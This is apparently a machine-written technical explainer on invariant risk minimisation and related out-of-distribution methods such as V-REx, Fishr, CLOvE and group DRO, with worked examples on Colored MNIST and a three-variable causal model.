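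$$s\,\big[a(a-1) + v_2(v_2-1)\big] + v_2^2 = 0.$$

A single environment gives one equation for two weights. Its solutions form an ellipse that includes the ordinary least-squares weights, so IRM with one environment chooses the same predictor as ERM. With a second value of $s$, the equation can hold for both only if the bracket and $v_2^2$ are each zero. Then $v_2 = 0$ and $v_1(v_1 - 1) = 0$, so $v_1$ is 0 or 1. When $s$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, the average squared error is 30 for $v_1 = 0$ and 15 for $v_1 = 1$. IRM minimises the training risk, so it selects $v_1 = 1$, the causal predictor.

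IRM reaches this answer where invariant causal prediction failed, because doubling the noise in $Y$ does not affect IRM's condition. But the evidence against $X_2$ is weak. The pooled regression, with weights 1/16 and 15/16, has a derivative of 0.59 in the first environment and −0.59 in the second, and the best multiplier for its outputs is 0.985 in the first and 1.008 in the second. The pooled regression also has one sixteenth of the causal predictor's squared error, so IRMv1 needs a very large $\lambda$ for the penalty on this small discrepancy to outweigh the difference in error.

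No finite $\lambda$ removes $X_2$ completely. Near the causal solution, the penalty can be as small as $0.8\,v_2^4$, which is almost flat. Minimising the objective numerically gives $X_2$ a weight of about 0.24 with $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and about 0.055 with $\lambda = 100{,}000$, which is the $\lambda$ in Arjovsky and colleagues' published sample program. Above that, a thousandfold increase in $\lambda$ reduces the weight only about tenfold. If an intervention holds $X_2$ at one million, the predictor trained with $\lambda = 100{,}000$ outputs about 55,000 whatever $Y$ is. That is far better than the pooled regression's 937,500, but the worst-case risk is still infinite.

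The objective is also non-convex, so gradient descent may stop at a poor solution. The predictor that outputs zero always satisfies the gradient condition. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that the result depends on where training starts.

They nevertheless had good results on a larger version of the example, with ten causes, ten effects and, in some variants, a hidden common cause. In half of the eight variants, an orthogonal matrix mixed the inputs, so no single input was a cause or an effect, and searching over subsets of inputs could not separate them. With 1,000 samples from each of three training environments, IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants, and its errors were usually orders of magnitude smaller than ERM's. They chose $\lambda$ using one of the training environments, so the comparison did not rely on data from a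 new one. However, the data came from linear equations of the kind that the penalty was derived for.

### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST is the experiment that Arjovsky and colleagues used to test IRMv1 on a neural network. They built it from MNIST in three steps:

1. Each image gets the label 0 if its digit is 0 to 4, and 1 if it is 5 to 9.
2. A random 25% of the labels flip, so a classifier that reads every digit perfectly is right only 75% of the time.
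3. Each digit becomes red or green. Red goes with label 1 and green with label 0, except that the colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

Colour is therefore 85% accurate across the two training environments and 10% accurate in the test environment. Without the label noise, shape would predict the label perfectly, and ERM could in principle reach zero error by ignoring colour. With the noise, colour predicts the training labels better than shape does, so using colour reduces the training error that ERM minimises.

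The gradient condition distinguishes a predictor that uses colour alone from one that uses shape alone. Suppose the labels are coded as −1 and 1, and each predictor outputs $b$ or $-b$ according to its feature. Under squared loss, the colour predictor's derivative is $2b(b - 0.6)$ in the first training environment and $2b(b - 0.8)$ in the second, so no non-zero $b$ makes both derivatives zero. The shape predictor's derivative is $2b(b - 0.5)$ in both environments, so $b = 0.5$ satisfies the condition.

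Kamath and colleagues solve this idealised problem, in which one bit stands for the digit's class and another for its colour. ERM outputs 0.89 when both bits indicate label 1, and −0.31 when the digit indicates 1 but the colour indicates −1, so its prediction matches the colour when the two bits disagree. IRM and its version with a scalar classifier both output 0.5 or −0.5, depending on the digit. In the test environment, half the mean squared error is 0.985 for ERM, 0.375 for IRM and 0.5 for a predictor that always outputs zero.

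Real networks came fairly close to this ideal. Arjovsky and colleagues trained small fully connected networks and reported the mean and standard deviation of accuracy over ten runs.

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 ± 0.2 | 17.1 ± 0.6 |
| IRM | 70.8 ± 0.9 | 66.9 ± 2.5 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 ± 0.2 | 73.0 ± 0.4 |
| Random guessing | 50 | 50 |
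| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% is higher than colour and shape together can achieve on fresh data from the training environments, so the network must also have memorised some of the random label flips. The greyscale network receives no colour information, so its accuracy shows how well this kind of network classifies the digits by shape. IRM comes within about six percentage points of that accuracy on the test environment, although its training does not specify that colour is the feature to ignore.

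IRM still uses colour to some extent. Its accuracy drops four points from training to test, whereas a network that ignored colour would be about equally accurate in both, as the greyscale one is. Arjovsky and colleagues also plotted how often the label is 1 for each value of the network's output, and found that the curves for the environments separate at extreme outputs. They suspect that the network had too few examples there to detect small differences between the training environments.

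### How the settings were chosen

The comparison in the table is unequal. According to Kamath and colleagues, Arjovsky and colleagues chose ERM's settings arbitrarily. For IRM, Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks with random settings and kept the settings that gave the highest minimum accuracy over all three environments, including the test environment. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes another invariance penalty and reuses the same code, gives the number of trials as 50. The selected settings included a penalty weight of about 91,257, which took effect at step 190 of 501.

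Because the settings were chosen using labelled test data, the 66.9% measures how well IRM can do with that help, not how well it does when the new environment is unknown. Averaging ten runs removes the luck of a single run but not this advantage. The same selection rule would have helped ERM too. A network that ignores its input is right about half the time in every environment, so any search that included such a network would have chosen it over the ERM network in the table. A fair comparison might therefore show a gap closer to 17 points than to 50.

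Kamath and colleagues reran the Colored MNIST experiment with squared loss and 100 random settings for each method, drawn from the same ranges. Across all runs, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM, so the choice of settings does not explain all of its advantage. Some IRMv1 runs found a good predictor, but the network with the lowest training objective, which someone without test data might pick, had a notably higher test loss than always predicting zero.

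When the penalty takes effect matters as much as its weight. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem ?* (2020) varied the step at which the original code raises the penalty, and found that IRM worked only for some values, roughly steps 200 to 300. With batch normalisation, which rescales the activations inside the network, IRM worked fairly consistently and did not need the sudden increase. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) also describes the schedule as critical for both IRM and its own method, and recommends raising the penalty after about 100 passes through the data. It suggests raising the penalty when the network starts to overfit the training environments, which can be detected without test data.

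*Understanding and Improving Feature Learning for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2023) gives a theoretical reason for delaying the penalty. It proves that a heavy IRMv1 penalty from the first step stops a simplified network from learning any features, however many training environments there are. After enough ordinary training, which learns both invariant and spurious features, the same penalty strengthens the invariant ones and suppresses the spurious ones. However, gradient descent that starts from the ERM solution may not reach the invariant one. *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) maps the IRMv1 objective for the two-bit problem and finds that the path from the ERM solution to the invariant one often goes uphill.

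Batch size also affects results. The original run used all 25,000 images from each environment at every step, and later methods did the same. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) finds that small batches improve every existing IRM method it tests on Colored MNIST, and make accuracy more even across test environments with different colour associations.

Researchers still tune on the test environment. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls a validation set from the test domain "the standard" for Colored MNIST and uses one. It adds that a period of ordinary ERM training can probably replace the more delicate penalty schedules. The training penalty is a poor substitute for a test-domain validation set. In experiments in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), several variants of IRM reduced the training penalty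 about equally well on Colored MNIST but differed markedly in the test environment.

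## What else can be held invariant, and how do the methods differ?

IRM requires the average label at each value of the representation to be the same in every environment. Related methods match other quantities across environments, such as the distribution of the features, the loss or the spread of the gradients. Most do this by adding a weighted penalty to the training risk, as IRMv1 does. Matching the same quantity can remove a spurious feature in one problem but keep it in another.

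### The distribution of the features

If a representation has the same distribution in every environment, the classifier on top of it may never receive unfamiliar inputs. Domain-adversarial training aims for such a representation by training two classifiers on the same features. One predicts the label, and the other, the domain classifier, predicts which environment an example came from. The feature network is trained to make the domain classifier fail.

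*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) trains the features and the domain classifier together, with a gradient reversal layer between them. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ in the backward pass, so the step that improves the domain classifier also changes the features to make its task harder. *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes the goal of training as a saddle point, where the features help to predict the label but not the domain. Both papers use unlabelled data from the target domain. This data is unavailable in domain generalisation, so the domain classifier is trained to distinguish the training environments instead.

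CORAL (correlation alignment) needs no domain classifier. With $Z_A$ and $Z_B$ for the features of examples from environments $A$ and $B$, it penalises

$$\lVert \operatorname{Cov}(Z_A) - \operatorname{Cov}(Z_B) \rVert_F^2,$$

the sum of the squared differences between the entries of the two covariance matrices. *Fishr* describes this as more powerful than matching only the average features, which an earlier method did.

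Neither method necessarily removes a spurious feature. In the cow example, the background matches the animal in 80% of pictures from the first country and 90% from the second, but half the pictures in each country show pasture. The distribution of backgrounds is therefore the same in both countries, as is the distribution of animal shapes. If the two features' errors are independent, their joint distribution differs slightly: 34% of pictures in the first country pair a cow-like shape with pasture, against 37% in the second. Dropping either feature removes that difference. Since background is 85% accurate on the pooled data and shape is 80% accurate, the training loss is lower if the network drops shape and keeps the background.

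Feature matching can also discard a cause. In the three-variable example of Arjovsky and colleagues, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance $s$ of $X_1$ and of the noise in $Y$ is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A linear feature $aX_1 + bX_2$ has variance $s\,[(a+b)^2 + b^2] + b^2$, which differs between the environments unless $a$ and $b$ are both zero. Exact covariance matching therefore forces a linear model to drop both variables. A nonlinear feature such as the sign of $X_1$ would satisfy the matching constraint, but the sign of $X_2$ would also satisfy it.

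### The limit under label shift

Suppose that half the patients at hospital A are ill and 90% of those at hospital B. If the features have the same distribution at both hospitals, any classifier that uses them flags the same share $p$ of patients at each. At hospital A, the share of wrong predictions is at least $|p - 0.5|$, because that many patients must have a prediction that differs from the truth for the totals to differ. The same reasoning at hospital B gives

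$$\text{error}_A + \text{error}_B \;\ge\; |p - 0.5| + |p - 0.9| \;\ge\; 0.4.$$

The two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points, so at least one is 20% or more. This holds however good the features are, even if some other classifier would make no mistakes at either hospital. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove the result for demographic groups rather than hospitals. They also show that approximate matching lowers this minimum only gradually, so if the shares of flagged patients differ by 10 percentage points, the error rates still add up to at least 30 percentage points.

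Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, had already proved a bound of this kind for domain adaptation. Their version uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and gives a weaker limit of about 7 points for the two hospitals. They also tested domain-adversarial training on three digit datasets whose label frequencies differ. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose within the first ten iterations and then gradually fell, while source accuracy kept rising. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes that methods which match features and minimise the source error are fundamentally flawed when label frequencies differ.

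Equal label frequencies do not make feature matching safe either. In a counterexample from Zhao and colleagues, the source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 in the right half, and the target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 in the left half. A classifier that assigns label 1 to inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 is correct on both domains. But a representation that shifts both intervals onto the range from 0 to 1 matches the two distributions perfectly while giving source and target inputs with opposite labels the same representation. Any classifier that uses this representation has source and target error rates that add up to 100%.

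Domain generalisation has an advantage here because the learner has labels from every training environment. The overlapping labels would raise the training loss, and reweighting the examples so that each environment has the same class frequencies removes the 40-point limit between training environments. In domain adaptation the target labels are missing, so the learner cannot directly use either the loss or the reweighting.

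### Features given the label

When labels are known, the learner can also match features separately within each class. Conditional adversarial training does this by having the domain classifier compare cows only with other cows, for example. This shows that the background is not invariant because, unlike the share of cows with a cow-like shape, the share in pasture differs between the countries. Label frequencies can differ between domains without causing problems, as long as each class looks the same everywhere.

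In domain adaptation, the method has to condition on predicted labels for the target domain. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, point out that this gives it the same problem with label shift as ordinary feature matching.

Conditioning on the true label works when the label causes the features, as a disease causes its symptoms, but it can fail when a feature causes the label. Suppose that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers have lung cancer at two hospitals, but 20% of patients smoke at the first and 50% at the second. Smokers then make up 71% of the cancer patients at the first hospital and 91% at the second. Exact matching within classes would discard smoking, although its relation to cancer is the same at both hospitals.

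*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (Huh and Baidya, 2022) proposes MRI, which matches only an average within each class instead of the whole distribution. IRM keeps the average label given the prediction, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$, constant across environments, whereas MRI keeps the average prediction given the label, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Y]$, constant. The practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$ is the same in every environment.

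In the cow example, if the labels and both features are coded as 1 and −1 and the prediction is $a$ times shape plus $b$ times background, then $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y]$ is $0.6a + 0.6b$ in the first country and $0.6a + 0.8b$ in the second. The condition requires these to be equal, which happens only if $b = 0$, so the predictor ignores the background. Because the condition is linear in the weights, training a linear predictor with a convex loss cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes every spurious feature from a linear predictor, provided that there are more environments than spurious dimensions and that the environments differ in sufficiently varied ways.

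Their proof assumes that the label distribution does not change. The three-variable example breaks that assumption, since the variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other. There $\mathbb{E}[f(X)\,Y] = s\,(v_1 + 2v_2)$ for weights $v_1$ and $v_2$, which is equal in both environments only if $v_1 = -2v_2$. The lowest-risk predictor that satisfies this has both weights at zero, so MRI-v1 discards the cause along with the effect.

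### Calibration in every environment

A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, so that 90% of the patients it gives a 90% chance of illness are ill. *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) proposes requiring calibration in each environment separately. If 85% of those patients are ill in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something whose relationship to illness differs between the hospitals. The background rule for cows also fails this requirement. When calibrated on the pooled data, it gives a picture of pasture an 85% chance of showing a cow, which is too high in the first country and too low in the second.

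Calibration in every environment is almost the same condition as IRM's. A classifier that is calibrated everywhere has the same average label at each output in every environment. Conversely, Wald and colleagues prove that one shared adjustment of the outputs makes any invariant binary classifier calibrated everywhere without raising its squared error in any environment. In practice, the penalties differ, because IRMv1 tests only whether scaling all the outputs would lower the loss, while a calibration penalty tests each level of confidence.

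Their penalty, CLOvE, adds up a calibration error over the environments. For $m$ examples from one environment, the error is

$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} (c_i - f_i)(c_j - f_j)\,k(f_i, f_j),$$

where $f_i$ is the classifier's confidence in its answer to example $i$, $c_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the kernel $k$ is largest when two confidences are close. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the differences $c_i - f_i$ average −0.1 around that level, so their products add up to a positive penalty. With unlimited data the penalty is zero only for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

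Calibration error is also useful for choosing between trained models. Wald and colleagues trained 100 networks on Colored MNIST with each of ERM, IRM and CLOvE, and measured calibration error on held-out data from the training environments. Calibration error had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty. On tumour images from an unseen hospital, fine-tuning with CLOvE raised an ERM network's accuracy from 67% to 76%, though the original network's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points across four runs.

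The theory is narrower than these experiments, covering linear models with Gaussian data and unlimited samples. In that setting, a linear classifier calibrated in every environment gives spurious features zero weight if there are more than twice as many environments as spurious features, barring coincidences in how the environments differ. Wald and colleagues call this a motivation more than a full justification. They also assume that the environment does not affect the label directly. For regression, they require the predictor to give the correct variance of $Y$ as well as its mean. In the three-variable example, no predictor based on $X_1$ can do that, because the variance of $Y$ given $X_1$ differs between the environments.

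Calibration alone does not make a classifier useful. If half the animals are cows in every country, a classifier that always predicts a 50% chance of a cow is calibrated everywhere, so CLOvE has to be combined with the ordinary training loss.

### IRM as a game

In *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020) keep IRM's condition but reach it differently. Each environment has its own classifier, and the model's prediction is the average of their outputs. Training updates the classifiers in turn, adjusting each one to lower the shared prediction's risk on its own environment's data. It stops at a Nash equilibrium, where changing any one classifier alone cannot lower the risk in its environment.

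Each environment can move the average to any value, so if none of them changes it, the average must already be optimal for all of them. This is why an equilibrium is invariant. When cows are judged by background, the first country's turn lowers the prediction for pasture to 80% and the second's raises it back to 90%, so the process does not settle. It does settle when cows are judged by shape, because 80% is optimal for both countries.

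Ahuja and colleagues prove that the equilibria of their game are exactly the invariant predictors, for any finite number of environments and for nonlinear models. In their experiments, the game matched or improved on IRM's accuracy with much less variation. But the equivalence means that a useless invariant predictor is also an equilibrium, such as one that always outputs the base rate when that rate is the same in every environment. Reaching an equilibrium therefore does not guarantee the lowest risk among invariant predictors, which IRM's full definition requires.

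### Equal risks

Risk extrapolation requires the model to have the same expected loss in every environment. Its main version, V-REx, minimises

$$\sum_{e} R^e(f) + \beta \operatorname{Var}\big(R^1(f), \dots, R^m(f)\big),$$

the sum of the $m$ training risks plus $\beta$ times their variance. On Colored MNIST this removes the colour, because colour has a different error rate in each training environment and shape has the same one in both. With the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had tuned on the test environment, Krueger and colleagues reached a test accuracy of 68.7%, compared with IRM's 66.9%.

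The two methods differ on the three-variable example. The causal predictor, which uses only $X_1$, has a risk of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. Predicting $Y$ from $X_2$ alone, with a weight of 1, gives a risk of 1 in both, because only the noise in $X_2$ remains. The V-REx objective is $30 + 25\beta$ for the causal predictor and 2 for the $X_2$ predictor, so V-REx ranks the spurious feature above the causal one at every $\beta$.

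In fact it moves further towards $X_2$ than ERM does. For weights $v_1$ and $v_2$ the risk is

$$s\,\big[(v_1 + v_2 - 1)^2 + (v_2 - 1)^2\big] + v_2^2.$$

This has the same value for $s = 10$ and $s = 20$ only if the bracket is zero, which requires $v_1 = 0$ and $v_2 = 1$. As $\beta$ grows, V-REx therefore approaches the predictor that copies $X_2$, which is even more vulnerable to interventions on $X_2$ than the pooled regression. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that V-REx does badly and IRM does well when label noise varies between environments.

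When the label noise is constant, requiring equal risks across environments can identify the cause. Suppose that $X_1$ and the noise in $Y$ both have variance 10 in two environments, while the noise in $X_2$ has variance 1 in one and 4 in the other. ERM puts a weight of 0.8 on $X_2$ and has risks of about 1 and 3. Any nonzero weight on $X_2$ makes the risks unequal here, so a large $\beta$ drives that weight towards zero, and V-REx approaches the causal predictor, which has a risk of 10 in both environments.

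Krueger and colleagues prove a more general version for linear models in which the label's mechanism and noise stay fixed. If the environments include interventions that set each input to three different values, only the causal coefficients give equal risks. With a wrong coefficient, the risk is a quadratic function of the value the input is set to, and a quadratic can take the required value at no more than two points. Invariant causal prediction is stricter because it requires the whole distribution of the residuals to match.

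V-REx can also protect against covariate shift, which IRM largely does not address. Suppose that inputs of one kind always have label 0 and inputs of another kind always have label 1, but the model is too simple to tell them apart and must output one number for all. The second kind makes up 10% of one training environment and 20% of the other. Under squared loss, ERM outputs 0.15, with risks of 0.09 and 0.16. Only an output of 0.5 equalises the risks, at 0.25 in every environment. If the second kind rises to 90%, ERM's risk is 0.65, but the equal-risk solution's is still 0.25. Krueger and colleagues use a similar example. They also note that V-REx cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise in the data, and may make predictions worse everywhere to equalise the risks.

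### Gradient variances

Several methods compare gradients, the directions in which each environment's data would change the network's weights. *Fishr* describes three that use the average gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$ from environments A and B. IGA penalises $\lVert g_A - g_B \rVert^2$, Fish rewards a large dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$, and AND-mask updates a weight only when its average gradients have the same sign across environments. But averaging loses information. At weights that minimise the loss in every environment, all the average gradients are zero, so comparing them reveals no differences between environments.

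*Fishr* therefore compares how much the gradients of individual examples vary across environments. If the vector $v_e$ contains the variance of these gradients for each weight in environment $e$, and $\bar v$ is the average of these vectors over the environments, the penalty is the mean of $\lVert v_e - \bar v \rVert^2$ over the environments. The penalty usually covers only the weights of the final classifier, to save computation.

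The argument for this penalty is based on the shape of the loss around the solution. If a small change to a weight hardly affects the loss in one environment but raises it sharply in another, the second environment constrains the weight more tightly. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures this curvature but takes a lot of computation for a large network. The gradient variances approximate its diagonal, so matching them across environments brings the curvatures closer together.

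Like V-REx, Fishr brings the risks closer together. For two classes, the derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the final bias is the predicted probability minus the label, and the average of its square is the mean squared error. Fishr can therefore have the same problem with unequal noise. In the three-variable example with squared loss, the Fishr penalty is about 3.7 million for the causal predictor and 2,000 for the one that copies $X_2$.

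### Robustness without invariance

Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) minimises the largest training risk, $\max_e R^e(f)$, and does not match any quantity across environments. The risk on a mixture of environments is the weighted average of their risks, so group DRO also minimises the worst risk over all mixtures of the training environments. It therefore guards against any change that amounts to a new mixture, and it needs no assumption about which relation stays fixed.

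Group DRO can still rely on a spurious feature if that feature helps in every training environment. On Colored MNIST, colour predicts the label correctly at least 80% of the time in any mixture of the two training environments, while shape does so only 75% of the time. In the comparison by Krueger and colleagues, group DRO reached a test accuracy of 22.3%, little better than ERM's 17.1%. In the three-variable example, every linear predictor's risk is at least as high at $s = 20$ as at $s = 10$, so group DRO returns the least-squares weights for $s = 20$, which are 0.05 on $X_1$ and 0.95 on $X_2$.

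This result depends on how the groups are defined. If each combination of label and colour is a group, a classifier that predicts from colour alone is always wrong in the groups where colour and label disagree, while one that predicts from shape is right 75% of the time in every group. The group DRO objective then strongly favours shape. But someone has to know that colour is the spurious feature and record it for every training image.

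MM-REx, a variant of V-REx, extends group DRO beyond mixtures of the training environments by allowing negative weights. With two environments and a minimum weight of −1, it minimises twice the larger risk minus the smaller one. Risks of 10 and 20 then give an objective of 30, as if the next environment continued the trend. Krueger and colleagues found V-REx more stable in training than MM-REx.

The table compares the methods for two environments $A$ and $B$.

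| What the method matches | Method | Penalty or objective | Main assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Domain-adversarial training | Success of the feature network in confusing a domain classifier | Label frequencies and useful features do not shift | Forced errors under label shift |
| Features | CORAL | $\lVert \operatorname{Cov}(Z_A) - \operatorname{Cov}(Z_B) \rVert_F^2$ | As above | Discards a cause whose variance changes |
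| Features given the label | Conditional adversarial training | As for domain-adversarial training, within each class | Each class looks the same everywhere | Discards a cause whose frequency changes |
| Average prediction given the label | MRI-v1 | $(\mathbb{E}_A[fY] - \mathbb{E}_B[fY])^2$ | Label distribution does not change | Discards useful features when it does |
| Average label given the prediction | CLOvE | Calibration error in $A$ plus that in $B$ | Label given the useful features does not change | Rejects genuine symptoms under label shift |
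| Average label given the representation | IRM games | Each environment minimises its own risk | As above | May settle on a useless predictor |
| Risks | V-REx | $\beta \operatorname{Var}(R^A, R^B)$ | Label noise is equal | Selects a spurious feature with equal risks |
| Gradient variances | Fishr | $\lVert v_A - v_B \rVert^2$, up to a constant | Risks and curvatures should agree | Similar to V-REx |
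| Nothing | Group DRO | $\max(R^A, R^B)$ | New environment is a mixture of training groups | Keeps a spurious feature that helps in every group |

### When correlations and inputs change together

A new hospital may have both different X-ray markings and older patients. Krueger and colleagues simulated such mixed shifts with three variants of Colored MNIST. In each, the link between colour and label varied between the training environments, as did the frequency of the classes, of particular digits or of particular shades. With IRM's original settings, V-REx did better than IRM on all three variants.

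They then tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance to check whether the choice of settings explained the result. When the training environments had little overlap, IRM never beat random guessing. V-REx beat it in 4.4% of trials with unbalanced classes, 23.7% with unbalanced digits and 2.0% with unbalanced shades. V-REx can therefore handle these shifts, but most settings fail, and finding a good one without test data would be hard.

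Comparing environment averages has another weakness under mixed shifts. In a training environment where nearly every cow stands in pasture, the few cows on beaches are the most informative examples but hardly affect the average. Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts*, give such examples more weight by training a second network to emphasise difficult examples within each environment, while keeping each environment's total weight the same. The method uses the weighted risk in both the training loss and an IRM-style penalty on the size of that risk's gradient. A further term keeps the weights from concentrating on a handful of examples.

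In the hardest synthetic test, an invariant feature agreed with the label 80% of the time in every environment. A spurious feature agreed with it 99.9% and 90% of the time in the two training environments, but only 20% and 0.1% of the time in the test environments, where the noise variance of both features was also at least ten times as large. The method's worst-group accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 60.5% for a version that used the weights in the training loss but not in the penalty. In the easiest test, the gap was 3.2 points. These accuracy figures are averages of three runs. The weaker version also concentrated its weights much more, giving an effective sample size of about 8% of the data, compared with 70% for the full method. This may explain part of the gap.

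Emphasising difficult examples is risky when some labels are wrong, because mislabelled examples also have high losses. On Colored MNIST, a network that ignores colour and reads every digit correctly still has a high loss on the 25% of images with flipped labels. Wang and colleagues deliberately corrupted training data and report that their method overweighted the corrupted examples less than simpler rules that always emphasise a fixed share of the highest losses.

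## Does the practical penalty pick out the invariant predictor?

IRM requires the final classifier to be the best possible classifier, of any form, in every environment, but IRMv1 only tests whether multiplying the outputs by a constant would lower the loss. In the idealised version of Colored MNIST, IRM and scalar IRM, its version with a scalar classifier, select the same predictor. Kamath and colleagues show that after a small change to the example's parameters, the two select different predictors, and scalar IRM can then select one that does worse than ERM's in a new environment.

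Their model replaces each image with two bits. The label $Y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability. $X_1$ stands for the digit's class and differs from the label with probability $\alpha$. $X_2$ stands for the colour and differs from the label with probability $\beta$, independently of $X_1$'s errors. $\alpha$ is the same in all environments, but $\beta$ varies. The original experiment has $\alpha = 0.25$, with $\beta = 0.1$ in one training environment and $\beta = 0.2$ in the other.

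Now let $\alpha = 0.1$, with $\beta = 0.2$ in one training environment and $0.25$ in the other. The digit predicts the label correctly 90% of the time, and the colour does so 80% of the time in the first environment and 75% in the second. This looks easier than the original problem, because the invariant feature is also the more accurate one. The table gives each method's loss (half the mean squared error) and its output when the digit indicates label 1. Flipping both bits changes the sign of the output.

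| Method | Output if colour agrees with digit | Output if colour disagrees | Loss at $\beta=0.2$ | Loss at $\beta=0.25$ | Loss at $\beta=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.9375 | 0.4464 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| IRM | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Scalar IRM | 0.9557 | 0.2943 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

These are the published losses. Recomputing them from the outputs gives 0.30 instead of 0.28 for ERM at $\beta = 0.9$ and confirms the rest, so the ranking doesn't change. Scalar IRM's output depends more on colour than ERM's does, which raises its loss when the colour reverses.

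ERM, IRM and scalar IRM all give an output with the same sign as the digit, so all three predict the label correctly 90% of the time whatever $\beta$ is. In this example, the damage is to confidence, which matters only to someone who relies on the size of the output.

### Errors that cancel

For squared loss, rescaling the outputs cannot lower the loss in an environment if $\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mathbb{E}[fY]$ there. We can check this for scalar IRM's predictor. At $\beta = 0.2$, both bits are right 72% of the time and both wrong 2% of the time. Only the digit is right 18% of the time, and only the colour 8%. So

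$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = 0.74 \times 0.9557^2 + 0.26 \times 0.2943^2 \approx 0.698,$$
$$\mathbb{E}[fY] = (0.72 - 0.02) \times 0.9557 + (0.18 - 0.08) \times 0.2943 \approx 0.698.$$

At $\beta = 0.25$ the same calculation gives 0.665 for both. The predictor therefore passes the test in both training environments.

This predictor passes the practical penalty because two errors cancel. When both bits indicate 1, the average label is 0.946 in the first environment and 0.929 in the second, so an output of 0.9557 is too high in both. When the digit indicates 1 and the colour indicates −1, the average label is 0.385 in the first and 0.5 in the second, so an output of 0.2943 is too low in both. Scaling all outputs down would reduce the first error and worsen the second by exactly as much. A classifier that could adjust large and small outputs separately would do better in both environments, so this predictor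 violates IRM's full constraint.

Huh and Baidya explain in general terms why the scalar condition is weaker than the full constraint. The full constraint requires the average label at each output to equal a function of that output that is the same in every environment, so the averages must agree across environments. The scalar condition only requires $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to equal $\mathbb{E}[f^2]$ within each environment, and both can change between environments. In the example, both are 0.698 in one environment and 0.665 in the other, so each environment satisfies the condition even though the values differ.

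A richer test would catch this predictor. If the classifier could also add a multiple of the cube of the output, each of the two errors would have to be zero, which is impossible in both environments at once. But the two-bit predictor has only two sizes of output, far fewer than a network has. Huh and Baidya find that the same weakness remains when the classifier is a mixture of several nonlinear functions.

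MRI-v1, the paper's own method, does solve this example. It requires $\mathbb{E}[fY]$ to be equal across environments, so the weight on colour must be zero, like the weight on the background in the cow example. The lowest-risk predictor that remains is $0.8X_1$, the same as IRM's.

### Why more environments of the same kind do not help

The extra solutions have a simple formula, which Kamath and colleagues credit to Léon Bottou, one of the authors of *Invariant Risk Minimization*. Let $a = 1 - 2\alpha$ and $b = 1 - 2\beta$, the correlations of digit and colour with the label. For $f = w_1X_1 + w_2X_2$, the scalar condition is

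$$w_1^2 + w_2^2 + 2w_1w_2ab = w_1a + w_2b.$$

Subtracting the equation for one environment from the equation for another, with a different $b$, leaves $2w_1w_2a = w_2$. One possibility is $w_2 = 0$, and then $w_1$ is 0 or $a$, which gives the zero predictor and the invariant one. The other is

$$w_1 = \frac{1}{2a}, \qquad w_2 = \pm\sqrt{\frac12 - \frac{1}{4a^2}}.$$

This second pair exists only if $a^2 > 1/2$, that is, when $\alpha$ is below about 0.146 or above about 0.854. The original Colored MNIST has label noise $\alpha = 0.25$, which is outside the range where the method fails. With logistic loss the lower cutoff is about 0.077, and Kamath and colleagues find a similar failure at $\alpha = 0.05$ with training $\beta$ values of 0.1 and 0.2. It is odd, and a little worrying, that the method fails when the invariant feature is very reliable.

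The formulas for $w_1$ and $w_2$ do not contain $b$, so a predictor that satisfies the condition in two environments satisfies it at every value of $\beta$. The same is true of nonlinear predictors, because the gradient for any fixed predictor is a linear function of $\beta$, and a linear function that is zero at two points is zero everywhere. Adding more environments therefore does not rule out any predictor that satisfies the condition in the first two.

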